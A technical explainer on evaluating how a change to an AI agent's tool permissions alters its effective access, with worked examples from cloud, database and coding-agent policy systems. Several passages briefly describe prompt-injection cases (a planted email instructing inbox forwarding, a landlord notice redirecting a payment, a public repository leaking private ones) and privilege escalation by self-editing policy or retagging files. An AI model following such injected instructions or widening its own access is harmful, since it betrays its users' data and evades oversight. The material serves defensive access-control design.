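# Permission-Delta Evaluation: Checking What a Change to an AI Agent's Tool Access Adds Before Approving It

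## What a permission delta is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. It might search a mailbox, read a file or run a command, then use the result to choose the next call. A policy is the set of rules that determines which calls are allowed. The permission delta of a proposed policy change is the set of calls that would become possible and the set that would stop being possible. Permission-delta evaluation means finding that delta before anyone approves the change.

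*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is harder for agents than for ordinary software. A reviewer can read a phone app's code to see why it needs each permission. An agent works from a plain-language task, which may change, and chooses its steps as it goes. Without fixed code to read, the reviewer can tell which of the new calls the agent could make, but not which it will make. The paper calls for policy languages that let people reason about how a new policy changes an agent's overall privilege.

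### How a call reaches the world

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments, and the program around the model runs the tool and returns the result. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, gives each tool a name and a schema, which describes the arguments the tool accepts. A sample call in the July 2026 post from Model Context Protocol (2026) contains the tool name `search` and one argument, `q`, with the value `otters`, but not the model's reasoning.

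The point where an agent requests a tool call is a natural place for a check. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a May 2026 post from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, treats the model as an untrusted actor because planted instructions or error can lead it to request almost anything. The post therefore puts the decision to allow a call outside both the agent and its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise has the model propose a call and requires the surrounding system to authorize it.

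*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) implements such a check. Each Progent rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. In the paper's running example, an agent must summarize a user's recent emails and post the summary to Slack. Its policy allows `read_emails` only with `recent=20`, and `send_slack_msg` only with `to=alice`. One of the emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction and calls `send_email`, the checker finds no rule that allows that tool and blocks the call. The checker only compares the tool's name and argument values with a list of rules, so its decision doesn't depend on what led the model to make the call.

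### The parts of a grant

The classical question of access control, as Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, put it, is whether a given subject may perform a given operation on a given object under given conditions. A grant is one permission in a policy, a "yes" to one question of that form. For an agent it has five parts:

- The method is the operation the call performs, such as read, list, send or delete. Sometimes it is the tool's name (`delete_file`) and sometimes an argument of a more general tool.
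- The resource selector picks out the objects the method may touch, by name, pattern or attribute. In `reports/*` the star is a wildcard. It matches any string, and so it also matches files that nobody has created yet.
- The environment is a separate copy of the system, such as staging, which exists for tests, or production, which real users depend on.
- The credential is the token, key or role with which the call proves its authority to the service it reaches.
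- The time window is the period in which the grant is valid.

Leaving a part out of a permission usually leaves that part unrestricted. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the `Bash` tool runs shell commands, and an allow rule containing only the word `Bash` covers all of them, just as `Bash(*)` does. Wei and Xiong similarly object that a permission on `mail.send` does not specify which mail the agent may send.

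In Cedar, the language AWS uses for its agent gateway, a policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, then specifies who is acting, which action and which resource. Conditions follow, and according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, they can refer to both the tool's parameters and the caller's token. The token is more trustworthy because the model cannot alter it. For example, one of AWS's sample rules allows bulk discounts for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from the token, but the quantity comes from the model's own call. The model can write any number there, and the rule can only reject quantities below 50.

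A policy also has to handle calls that no grant covers and calls on which two rules disagree. Usually, it refuses any call that no rule allows (default denial), and an explicit deny, a rule written to refuse calls, overrides any allow. AWS's *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* shows both in a small policy. One statement allows every action in the access-management service whose name starts with `Get` or `List`. The other denies every action whose name ends in `Report`. `CreatePolicy` matches neither statement, so the service refuses it by default. `GetOrganizationsAccessReport` matches both, so the deny overrides the allow and the service refuses it.

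Claude Code follows the same order but adds "ask" rules, which require a person's confirmation. It checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, regardless of how specific each rule is. A deny on `aws *` therefore blocks `aws s3 ls` even if another rule allows that exact command.

These conventions already make a change hard to judge by eye. If an administrator later grants `GenerateCredentialReport` under the AWS policy above, nothing new becomes possible, because the old deny still covers it. Deleting a deny can do a great deal more:

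```
before   allow read on *;  deny read on payroll/*
after    allow read on *
```

The policy got shorter, nobody wrote a new allow, and the agent can now read the payroll files.

### Allowed calls before and after

Write P for the policy before a change and P' for the policy after it. Shi and colleagues define the allowed set of a policy, A(P), as all the calls it lets through unaltered:

A(P) = { c | P(c) = c }

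Here c is a call and P(c) is what the checker returns for it: the call itself if the policy permits it, and some fallback, such as an error message, if not. The permission delta then consists of two sets, where the sign ∖ means "without the members of":

added calls = A(P') ∖ A(P)

removed calls = A(P) ∖ A(P')

Either set of calls can be too large to list, because a wildcard covers objects that do not exist yet and a text argument can hold any string. Tools that compute the delta therefore use a solver to compare the rules as logical formulas.

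Even without a list, it is possible to ask whether each set is empty, and that gives four outcomes. If both are empty, the policies are equal. The second grant below is redundant, because the first already covers it:

```
before   allow read on reports/*
after    allow read on reports/*;  allow read on reports/may.csv
```

If the change only removes calls, it is a narrowing:

```
before   allow read, list on reports/*
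after    allow read on reports/*
```

If it only adds calls, it is a pure expansion:

```
before   allow read on reports/*
after    allow read on reports/*;  allow read on invoices/*
```

And if it does both, it is a mixed change:

```
before   allow read on reports/*
after    allow read on invoices/*
```

Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, sort pairs of policies into the same four groups. They call the last one "incomparable" because neither policy contains the other. They had GPT-4, by now an old model, write 47 AWS policies from loose plain-English descriptions and compared each with the policy its description came from. Most were incomparable with the original. Anyone who rewrites a policy from a description can expect to lose some calls and gain others.

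Mixed changes are also where a careless definition goes wrong. The overview of the Progent paper describes an expansion as a change that makes the allowed set strictly larger, and everything else as a narrowing. Read literally, that would let the swap from `reports/*` to `invoices/*` pass as a narrowing. The formal definition later in the paper is the safer one, and the one that Progent's algorithm uses: a change is an expansion if P' permits at least one call that P does not. On that definition a mixed change is an expansion, and so it needs approval. It stays an expansion even when the total number of allowed calls falls. A policy that gives up a thousand reads and gains one delete is smaller, and somebody still has to decide about the delete. (Equal policies count as a narrowing on the formal definition, since every call that P' permits was already permitted.)

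### Comparing text and comparing meaning

A version-control tool shows a reviewer which lines of a policy changed, but not which tool calls the change affects. The number of changed lines is a poor guide to the number of affected calls.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a photo-sharing application whose original policy is a single statement that lets users view or comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and not private. A developer splits this into three tidier statements: owners may view and comment, anyone may view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may do either with a private photo. The comparison tool reports that the new policy is less permissive, though the two look equivalent. The new `forbid` overrides the owner's `permit`, so people lose access to their own private photos. A second rewrite attaches the privacy exception to the image-file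 statement alone. The tool proves that this version allows exactly the same requests as the original, even though it is longer and structured differently.

A change that looks like a restriction can also expand a permission. AWS gives the example of a discount rule with an exception for limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 units. This narrows the exception, so the rule permits more. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now goes through.

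A one-character edit can greatly expand what a rule allows. Another rule in the same post allows a discount when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every request. If the second number had originally been 10, the rule would have refused the discount on orders of 10 to 99 units, except to platinum customers, who qualify at any quantity. Changing that 10 to 100 would have removed the limit. In Claude Code, deleting a space can also make a rule broader. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls` and its arguments, while `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

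This has happened in practice. InfoQ's *Two Missing Characters* (2026) reports a flaw that the security company Wiz found in four of AWS's open-source code repositories. A filter was supposed to let only trusted accounts start automated builds, and it checked their ID numbers against a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. The expression lacked `^` and `$`, the characters that tie a pattern to the start and end of the text, so it also accepted any longer ID that contained a trusted one. An attacker with such an ID could pass the filter and gain administrative rights over a repository. A line-by-line comparison with a correct filter would have shown a difference of two characters. AWS (2026) confirmed the bypass, fixed it within 48 hours, and found no sign in its logs that anyone besides Wiz had used it.

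### The report agent's request

One example is enough to carry the rest of the subject. A report agent may read and list 400 files under `reports/` in staging. To finish its job it also needs to delete 40 temporary files there. Someone files a request to widen the policy, and the request asks for delete on `*` in staging and production:

```
now         allow read, list on reports/*   in staging
requested   allow delete     on *           in staging, production
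```

The request adds to the existing grants and removes no calls, so the change is a pure expansion. It is one line of text with one new method, but the set of calls it adds includes the 40 deletions the agent needs and every other deletion that `*` allows across both environments. The number of extra deletions depends on what the two environments contain. The request doesn't specify a credential or a time window.

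A designer can narrow such a request at more than one level. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, and Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which to apply it to an agent.

The coarsest is the tool inventory, the set of tools the model can see. AWS's gateway leaves a tool out of the list it sends to the agent if the policy would refuse every call to it, and a Claude Code deny rule that names only the tool has a similar effect. This is too blunt for the report agent, which needs a delete tool, because the inventory doesn't limit what a visible tool can delete. Zhou and Zhang (2026) likewise insist in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent doesn't have authority to use a tool just because the tool is available.

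The next level is the single call, or invocation, where the test is whether the current step of the task needs the tool. A policy could offer delete only during the clean-up step and withdraw it afterwards. The argument level limits the values inside the call, such as the path, the recipient or the amount. The report agent's request is most obviously too broad at this level, since a selector for the 40 temporary files in staging would have been enough.

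The data level controls how much of a tool's output goes back to the model. The report agent might need file names but not the customer details inside the files, and the tool can blank out those details before it returns its output. A change at this level may not appear in the permission delta, because the agent makes the same call before and after the change and only the output differs.

The fifth level, delegation, matters when an agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent. If the report agent delegates summarizing to a helper, the helper needs read access but not delete access. Each sub-agent therefore needs its own allowed set. If the helper instead inherits the parent's credential, widening the parent's policy also widens the helper's access.

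## Establishing what the agent can do before and after the change

The report agent's request would allow delete on `*` in staging and production, but a deletion succeeds only if the storage service also accepts it. If the agent's credential lacks delete permission in production, approving the request would not let the agent delete anything there. If the credential already has that permission, only the agent's policy has been preventing those deletions.

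The reviewer therefore has to compare the agent's effective access before and after the change, meaning the calls that every layer of policy and the credential's own rights allow. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) define a nearly identical quantity, the set of operation–resource pairs an agent can cause a deployment to perform, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

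The reviewer builds the before and after states in six steps. They list the identities the agent acts under, collect the rules at each layer, resolve roles and groups into individual permissions, combine the layers, map each tool to the service operations it triggers, and freeze both versions.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Surapani and colleagues point out that an action can involve four different parties: the one that chooses it, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call. They sort parties into five kinds: human users, the organization that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the endpoints where tools do their work. A reviewer can go down that list and note which credentials each party holds or lends.

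In a July 2026 post on least privilege, Microsoft describes teams that can't tell whether their agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated permissions, or a mix of the two. Microsoft's own Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs cloud services, uses both. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent has a managed identity, an account that Azure creates alongside it. With the "Reader" permission level, that account can view resources and query logs but can't restart a service. It can still close alerts and change monitoring settings, because every agent also gets the Monitoring Contributor role. When the account lacks a right, the agent can ask an administrator to authorize the operation, which then runs with the administrator's permissions. An inventory that covered only the managed identity would miss every call an administrator could authorize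 this way.

### Collecting the rules and resolving roles

The rules that affect one object are often set in several places. In Google Cloud, an object has its own allow and deny policies and inherits others from the project, folder and organization that contain it. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot policies* explains that a person needs the Security Reviewer role on the whole organization to see all of these policies, so someone with rights on a single project can't complete this step alone.

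The collected rules will name roles and groups, and the reviewer has to replace each name with the permissions behind it. For example, in the database PostgreSQL, a role can be a user or a group. PostgreSQL's *GRANT* defines a role's privileges as the sum of the privileges granted to it directly, those of the roles it belongs to, and those of `PUBLIC`, an implicit group that contains every role.

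An administrator can set up a group membership so that the member doesn't inherit the group's privileges. The member can usually still use them by sending the command `SET ROLE`, so the inventory should include them if the agent can send that command. A table's owner has all privileges on it by default, and a superuser can reach every object regardless of grants. Revoking a privilege on one column has no effect if the role holds the same privilege on the whole table.

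### How layers combine

Some permission layers add access, so their combined effect is a union of the calls each one allows. Others cap access, so a call must also fall within the cap, which makes the effect an intersection. An explicit deny removes calls. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes all three. Within one account, either a policy attached to a user or a policy attached to a resource can allow a call. A permissions boundary, which sets the most a user may ever do, caps access, as do the policies an organization imposes on its accounts. Any of these policies can also contain a deny.

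Suppose a user's access to one folder depends on these rules:

```
identity policy   allow read, write, delete
boundary          allow read, write, list
explicit deny     write
effective         read
```

The first two layers both allow read and write, and the deny removes write, leaving only read. Adding list to the identity policy would make list possible, removing the boundary would make delete possible, and lifting the deny would make write possible. Comparing the identity policy with its earlier version would show only the first of these changes.

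The general rules aren't enough to determine what an agent can do in a real product, because products make exceptions. In AWS's evaluation order, for example, the boundary limits access that a resource's policy grants to a role, but not access the policy grants to a specific session, meaning one temporary login under that role (AWS, 2025). Because nearly identical grants can have different effects, the reviewer has to follow the product's documented order.

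*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) describes a design that relies on intersection throughout. It allows a tool call only if eight conditions all hold, including the user's role, the agent's list of tools, a data policy, a budget and any required approval. Loosening one condition therefore adds only the calls that already satisfy the other seven.

### Azure SRE Agent's layers

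Microsoft's *Tool access policies* describes three levels of rules for Azure SRE Agent. Administrators set global rules, which can allow a tool, deny it or require approval ("ask"). Custom-agent rules apply to one specialized agent, and thread rules apply to one conversation. Both of these can only allow tools. Any user can add a thread rule.

Azure SRE Agent checks global deny rules first, then allow rules from any level, then global ask rules. Claude Code checks ask rules before allow rules, so a call that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule can pause in Claude Code but run in Azure SRE Agent.

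Microsoft's sample configuration shows the layers at work on `kubectl`, a command-line program for managing software on a cluster of machines. The global rules deny `kubectl delete` and require approval for `kubectl apply`, which changes what is running. A custom agent's own rules then allow `apply` and `rollout`:

| Command | Global rules alone | With the custom agent's rules |
|---|---|---|
| `kubectl delete` | blocked | blocked |
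| `kubectl apply` | ask | runs |
| `kubectl rollout` | no match | runs |
| `kubectl scale` | no match | no match |

The global file is the same in both columns, but the custom agent can now change running software without asking anyone.

When no rule matches, the call usually runs, whereas AWS and many others deny by default. Deleting a global deny may therefore open up the commands it covered, even if no one adds an allow rule. The exception is a tool that requires approval, either by its own setting or through the connector that supplies it. The agent pauses before using such a tool in Review mode but goes ahead in Autonomous mode. Ask rules also depend on the mode, because Autonomous mode approves them automatically. Switching to Autonomous mode can therefore remove human approval from many calls at once, without a change to any rule. A reviewer should record "runs", "asks" and "blocked"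 as separate outcomes, and treat a move from "asks" to "runs" as an expansion of what the agent can do unattended.

Hooks take precedence over all of these rules. They are scripts or model-based judges that an administrator can set to run before a tool call. If an administrator's hook returns "allow", the call goes ahead even if a global rule denies it. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, sub-agents can't stop to ask a user, so a hook that returns "ask" before a sub-agent's call blocks it. The same hook can therefore affect a parent agent and its sub-agent differently.

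None of these settings gives the agent new rights in Azure. A built-in tool can do only what the managed identity's permissions allow, or what the administrator's permissions allow when an administrator has authorized the operation. Connections to other clouds work similarly. Microsoft notes that choosing "Write" for a Google Cloud connection gives the agent no new permissions there. The setting lets the agent do more only if the Google Cloud identity it uses already has the necessary permissions.

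### From tools to service operations

A tool policy lists tool names, while a database or storage service checks operations such as `DELETE` on a table. The reviewer therefore needs a map from each tool to the operations it can trigger and the credential it uses. The tool server often doesn't check access to each tool separately. *AI Identity* (2026) describes how an agent that has logged in to a Model Context Protocol server can use every tool on it without further credential checks, and how those tools share the server's own privileges.

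*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists each tool of its intrusion-investigation agent next to the cloud permissions the tool needs, and runs each tool under a separate role that has only those permissions. Even if a tool is misused, it can't exceed the permissions listed for it.

Without such roles, the reviewer has to check what input each tool accepts. A tool with one fixed function can trigger only the operations in its code, but one that passes along whatever command the model writes can trigger anything its credential permits, which is often more than the tool's purpose requires.

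### One tool, a hundred new operations

Suppose an agent has a tool called `run_query`, which sends any SQL statement the model writes to a PostgreSQL database with 50 tables. The tool connects under the role `report_reader`, which has `SELECT`, the right to read rows, on three tables. An administrator then runs one command:

```
GRANT table_maintenance TO report_reader;
```

The role `table_maintenance` has `INSERT` and `DELETE` on all 50 tables, and `report_reader` inherits both. Nobody has touched the agent's tool policy.

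| | Before | After | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent may call | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tables with `SELECT` | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Tables with `INSERT` | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tables with `DELETE` | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Method–table pairs | 3 | 103 | 100 |

The tool-level delta is empty, but the effective delta is 100 new method–table pairs. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) similarly represents a database role as a set of table, column and operation combinations. The count here omits columns because each grant covers a whole table.

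The administrator's command contains no table name or method, so a reviewer would learn very little from it without looking up what the role grants. Even if the administrator had turned inheritance off, the model could have gained the same 100 pairs by writing `SET ROLE` into a query, as long as that command was still available.

The new `DELETE` rights also work differently on different tables. PostgreSQL's *Privileges* explains that a `DELETE` that picks out rows by their contents also needs `SELECT`, because the database has to read the columns to find those rows. The agent lacks `SELECT` on 47 of the 50 tables. It can't delete only last year's orders from one of those tables, but it can empty the table by sending a `DELETE` with no condition.

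This assumes that `run_query` passes on whatever it receives. If its code reliably rejected everything except reads, that would be another cap, and the effective delta would be empty. A reviewer would have to verify the code before relying on that cap.

### Freezing the two versions

The before state should be a saved copy of every input to the calculation: the rules at each layer, role memberships, run modes, hooks, tool versions and the list of resources. It should also record when these were read and by which account. The reviewer then applies the proposed edit to a second copy and runs the same calculation on both, so any difference in the results comes from the edit. Reading the live system again a week later would mix in other people's changes.

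A snapshot of the rules may show a change shortly before the service enforces it. Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies* warns that access changes take time to spread through the system. A test call made just after an edit can succeed or fail under the old rules.

### Errors and how they show

The most common shortcut is to compare one policy file instead of the combined result. Reviewers can spot this mistake when a real call contradicts the prediction, such as when Azure SRE Agent runs a command that a global deny covers. Microsoft logs every case where a hook overrides a policy, so the reviewer can check those logs first. In the database example, the reviewer would see a successful `DELETE` from an agent whose tool policy hadn't changed in months.

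A tool's name can be misleading. `run_query` sounds like a tool for reading data, but it may also be able to change it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how reliable names and descriptions are, using 120 tools that three people had labeled by the kinds of action they perform. Matching keywords in the name or description gave exactly the right set of labels for 43.3% of the tools. Sorting tools into broad read, write and admin scopes did so for 16.7%. A language model that also read the description of the tool's inputs labeled 72.5% correctly, or 69.0% of the 100 tools that Yan hadn't used to refine its instructions. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary ones may be easier to label.

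Even a perfect score there would show only that the labels match the tools' descriptions, because the human labelers worked from the same text. No central authority checks those descriptions, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) notes that the model choosing a tool doesn't see its code either. If a description is wrong, the error becomes visible when the service's own log contains an operation that the map doesn't list for that tool.

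A reviewer may also mistake a layer they can't read for an empty one. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot IAM permissions* describes a tool that avoids this by reporting "Unknown" for any policies the person asking can't view. The reviewer should carry that value through the calculation. Under AWS's rules, one visible deny blocks a call whatever the hidden layer contains, but in Azure SRE Agent the result is still unknown, because the hidden layer could be a hook that overrides the deny.

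A blank entry can mislead even a reviewer with full access. In PostgreSQL's listing of privileges, an empty column means that the object has its default privileges, which always include full rights for the owner. Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of newer PostgreSQL documentation, adds that the listing shows `(none)` for an object on which nobody has any privileges. Calls that succeed even though a layer has no recorded rules are a sign that the blank is misleading.

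The last error is using a stale baseline. Suppose the reviewer's saved copy of the before state dates from March, when `report_reader` still had `DELETE` on all 50 tables. An administrator revoked that access in April, and a request in May would restore it. The request adds nothing compared with the March copy, but it would add 50 method–table pairs to the agent's current access. Recomputing the before state right before the decision reveals the error, because the result won't match the saved copy.

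## Comparing methods and resources together

The last section counted the `run_query` agent's new rights in method–table pairs. A grant that lists several methods and several resources allows every listed method on every listed resource, so pairs are the natural unit to count. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) uses a formal model of AWS policies that works the same way. A request satisfies a rule if its user, action, resource and circumstances each match any of the values the rule lists for them. A grant with m methods and a selector that matches n objects therefore covers m × n pairs, or somewhat fewer if some methods don't apply to some objects. The report agent's existing grant, read and list on 400 files, covers 800 pairs.

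### One method on every file

Suppose the reviewer's inventory shows 12,000 files in staging and 180,000 in production. The 400 report files, including the 40 temporary ones, are in staging. The pending request adds one method, delete, on `*` in both environments. A hypothetical second request looks much longer because it adds five read-type methods on the 400 report files: previewing a file, searching its text, and reading its size, checksum and version history.

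| Proposed addition | Methods | Files matched | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five read-type methods on `reports/*`, staging | 5 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Delete on the temporary files, staging | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Delete on `reports/*`, staging | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Delete on `*`, staging | 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Delete on `*`, staging and production | 1 | 192,000 | 192,000 |

The one-method request adds 192,000 pairs, which is 96 times as many as the five-method request adds and 4,800 times as many as the 40 deletions the agent needs. Dropping production would remove 180,000 pairs, but the remaining 12,000 would still be 300 times as many as the agent needs. Limiting the selector to `reports/*` in staging would leave 400 pairs, ten times as many as the agent needs.

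A reviewer who checks the list of methods and the list of resources separately can miss a large part of a change. Suppose someone folds the request into the existing grant:

```
before   allow read, list          on reports/*  in staging
after    allow read, list, delete  on *          in staging, production
```

The new method, delete, adds 400 pairs on the files the agent already had. The 191,600 newly matched files add 383,200 pairs with the two methods it already had. But the agent can also delete all 191,600 new files, and neither check counts those deletions. In general, adding a methods and b objects to a grant with m methods and n objects adds

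(m + a)(n + b) − mn = an + mb + ab

pairs, and the separate checks leave out ab. The full total here is 575,200.

Ordinary access tokens have the same structure. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub using an older type of token with the broad `repo` permission. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. For a user with 30 repositories, that is about 1,200 tool–repository pairs. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of these pairs, both read-only. A malicious instruction in a public repository reportedly led an agent with this kind of access to read and publish its user's private repositories. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented this.

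In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a policy improves when it checks a call's arguments as well as its tool name. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. For each of 97 harmless tasks, they generated calls that the task didn't need and tested which ones a defense would let through. In one task, the agent has to raise a rent payment, scheduled transaction 7, to its new amount. An attacker has planted an instruction in the landlord's notice to use the same tool to make transaction 6 pay the attacker's account. A policy that lists only tool names must either allow both calls or block both.

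Across all the tasks, a policy that permitted the right tools with any arguments let through 35.5% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, while a policy that permitted only the right arguments let through 0.2%. Sharma and colleagues wrote the exact policy from the benchmark's own answers, so its result is roughly the best possible, not what a designer could expect. The exact policy also blocked at least one needed call in 21 of the 92 tasks they could grade, while the tool-name policy blocked none. Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluators should count such false denials along with the attacks a mechanism prevents.

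### Reach, consequence and reversibility

A change's reach is the number of objects it exposes. An approver also needs to know the consequence, meaning what the agent could do to each object, and the reversibility, meaning whether anyone could undo what the agent did.

Reviewers can rank methods by consequence, from reading an object to changing it, deleting it, sending it outside the organization and, finally, granting others access to it. Cloud products already use similar rankings. Parkinson and colleagues note that AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management, and that GitHub's repository roles run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. Neither scheme has a class for sending data outside the organization, so a reviewer has to mark those methods separately. Granting access ranks highest because one such call can make many others possible.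 For example, permission to edit the agent's own policy is a single method-resource pair, but the agent could use it to give itself permission for all 192,000 deletions.

Reversibility depends on the surrounding system as well as the method. A deleted file can be recovered if the storage service keeps old versions, but is otherwise permanently lost. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily move, with one that emails people outside the organization. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale.

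The framework treats access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the ability to write and reversibility as separate factors. In one of its case studies, an automation company called Dayos put an agent in charge of its internal IT tickets. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves password resets without an engineer, but it needs an engineer's approval to correct how two systems exchange data, and it never handles production deployments or permission changes. A password reset and a permission change may each affect just one account, so counting the affected objects would give them the same score.

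Irreversible calls seem to be rare in practice. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. That is still about 8,000 calls. The figure covers only calls the agents made, and their permissions may allow many irreversible calls they haven't made.

### Why one number can't rank requests

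A plain count of risky tools doesn't account for how serious their effects are or whether they can be undone. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) counts the risky tools visible to an agent but adds a weighted score, because the count treats `transfer_funds` and `update_event` as equally severe.

The choice of weights can change a ranking considerably. Sharma and colleagues give each unneeded call a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects a third party or moves money. Of the 11 combinations of defense and language model they compared, Permission Assistant running on Claude Sonnet 5 left the least excess access open under these weights, but it ranked seventh when every call counted the same. The rankings changed less under other weightings that still gave more harmful calls more weight.

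When requests differ greatly in size, adding up weights can rank many small harms above a more serious one. With the weights above, 2,000 reads would score 2,000, while the irreversible deletion of 200 production files would score 1,800. Sharma and colleagues chose the weights to compare defenses on a fixed set of calls, so this isn't an error on their part, but it makes a weighted total a poor way to rank requests. Parkinson and colleagues propose a simpler scale for their own system: 1 for read, 3 for write and 9 for administer. They state that the resulting score doesn't estimate loss. The scale also leaves out confidentiality, because reading a private file scores the same as any other read. Their system handles that risk separately.

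It is better to keep the factors in separate columns. The table below assumes the team can rebuild staging from scratch and that production has nightly backups.

| Proposed addition | Reach | Consequence | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five read-type methods on `reports/*`, staging | 400 files | read | nothing to restore, but nobody can take back a leak |
| Delete on the temporary files, staging | 40 files | delete | the agent can create them again |
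| Delete on `*`, staging | 12,000 files | delete | the team can rebuild staging |
| Delete on `*`, production | 180,000 files | delete | backups restore all but the latest changes |
| Email any report to an outside address | 400 files | send outside | nobody can recall a sent email |
| Edit the agent's own policy | one policy | grant access | the team can restore the policy, but not undo every call made meanwhile |

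One request is clearly riskier than another if it is at least as bad in every column and worse in at least one. By that test, deleting anything in production is riskier than deleting anything in staging. The test can't rank deleting production files against emailing reports externally. Deletion could affect 450 times as many files, but backups can restore most of those, while no backup can undo an email. The approver has to judge which is worse based on what the reports contain.

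### Selectors that match more than they appear to

The reach column is only as accurate as the reviewer's reading of the selector. A bare `*`, which also covers files that don't exist yet, is at least easy to notice.

A star can also stand in for the method, which is easier to overlook. In Claude Code, `Bash(git *)` allows every command of the version-control program git. Anthropic recommends putting the star after the word that determines what git does, as in `Bash(git log *)`, which only shows history. The star in `Bash(git * main)` covers every git command and every option before the command, including one that makes git run another program of the model's choosing. This is easy to miss because the rule ends in a branch name, which makes it look narrow. Similarly, `Bash(devbox run *)` allows the deletion command `devbox run rm -rf .`, because Devbox runs whatever command comes next.

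A prefix that stops in the middle of a name can match more than intended. `project-data/*` covers one folder, while `project-*` also covers `project-payroll` and anything else that starts with `project-`. Vatsa and colleagues give this as an example of what a language model might write when asked to let developers read "project files". In another of their examples, a request about storage for logs and backups becomes access to any storage bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name, which would include `catalog-images`.

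A program can make the same mistake when it enforces a correct rule. Anthropic published a file server for the Model Context Protocol that let users list the directories an agent could open. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes how the server only checked whether a requested path started with the text of a listed one. A user who listed `/mnt/finance/data` therefore also gave the agent `/mnt/finance/data-archived`. Comparing the written policies would not have revealed the extra access, because the policy named the right directory and the server applied it wrongly. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10 for severity, and Anthropic has since fixed it.

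Selecting a parent folder usually selects everything beneath it, at any depth. On AWS, the `*` wildcard also matches slashes. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives the pattern `amzn-s3-demo-bucket/*/test/*`, which matches `amzn-s3-demo-bucket/1/2/3/test/4/object.jpg` even though it seems to describe a `test` folder one level down. Similarly, `finance/*` would include `finance/payroll/2026/may.csv`, whether or not the person who wrote the rule knew about the payroll folder.

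Other selectors pick out objects by a tag, which is a label stored with the object. They are precise only as long as the agent can't edit the tag:

```
allow delete on files tagged cleanup=yes   in staging, production
allow tag    on *                          in staging, production
```

If 40 files have the tag today, counting them gives 40 possible deletions. But the agent can tag any file and then delete it, so it can delete all 192,000 with one extra call per file. A request to add the second grant to a policy that already has the first would look routine and harmless. The reviewer should find out who can set any attribute a selector relies on. AWS puts tagging actions in a separate Tagging class, which makes them easier to find.

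The reach of an "everything except" selector is hard to see because its text names only the objects it leaves out. AWS's keyword for these selectors is `NotResource`. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* warns administrators never to use it to allow all actions on everything except a bucket called `HRBucket`. Such a rule covers every other resource in every AWS service, including the policies themselves, so users could give themselves access to `HRBucket` by writing a new policy.

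The same keyword is much safer in a deny statement. AWS's example denies a payroll group access to all storage resources except the payroll folder. The deny automatically covers any folder added later, whereas an "everything except" allow would grant access to it.

### Merging two grants

Policies accumulate grants, and people tidy them up. AWS also limits how long a policy can be, which gives administrators a practical reason to combine statements. Suppose a policy lets an agent read folder A and delete files in folder B:

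```
before   allow read on A;  allow delete on B
after    allow read, delete on A, B
```

The new rule has the same two methods and two folders, but it covers four combinations instead of two. The agent can now also delete files in A and read files in B. The number of unrequested combinations grows quickly with the number of grants. Ten grants, each with a different method and folder, cover ten combinations, but merging them into one rule covers 100, including 90 that nobody requested.

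This could happen to the report agent even after a careful review. Suppose the approver narrows the agent's request to deleting only the 40 temporary files. The policy then has 840 pairs, 800 from the old grant and 40 from the new one. If someone later combines both grants into read, list and delete on `reports/*`, the total rises to 1,200. The additional 360 pairs allow the agent to delete the actual reports.

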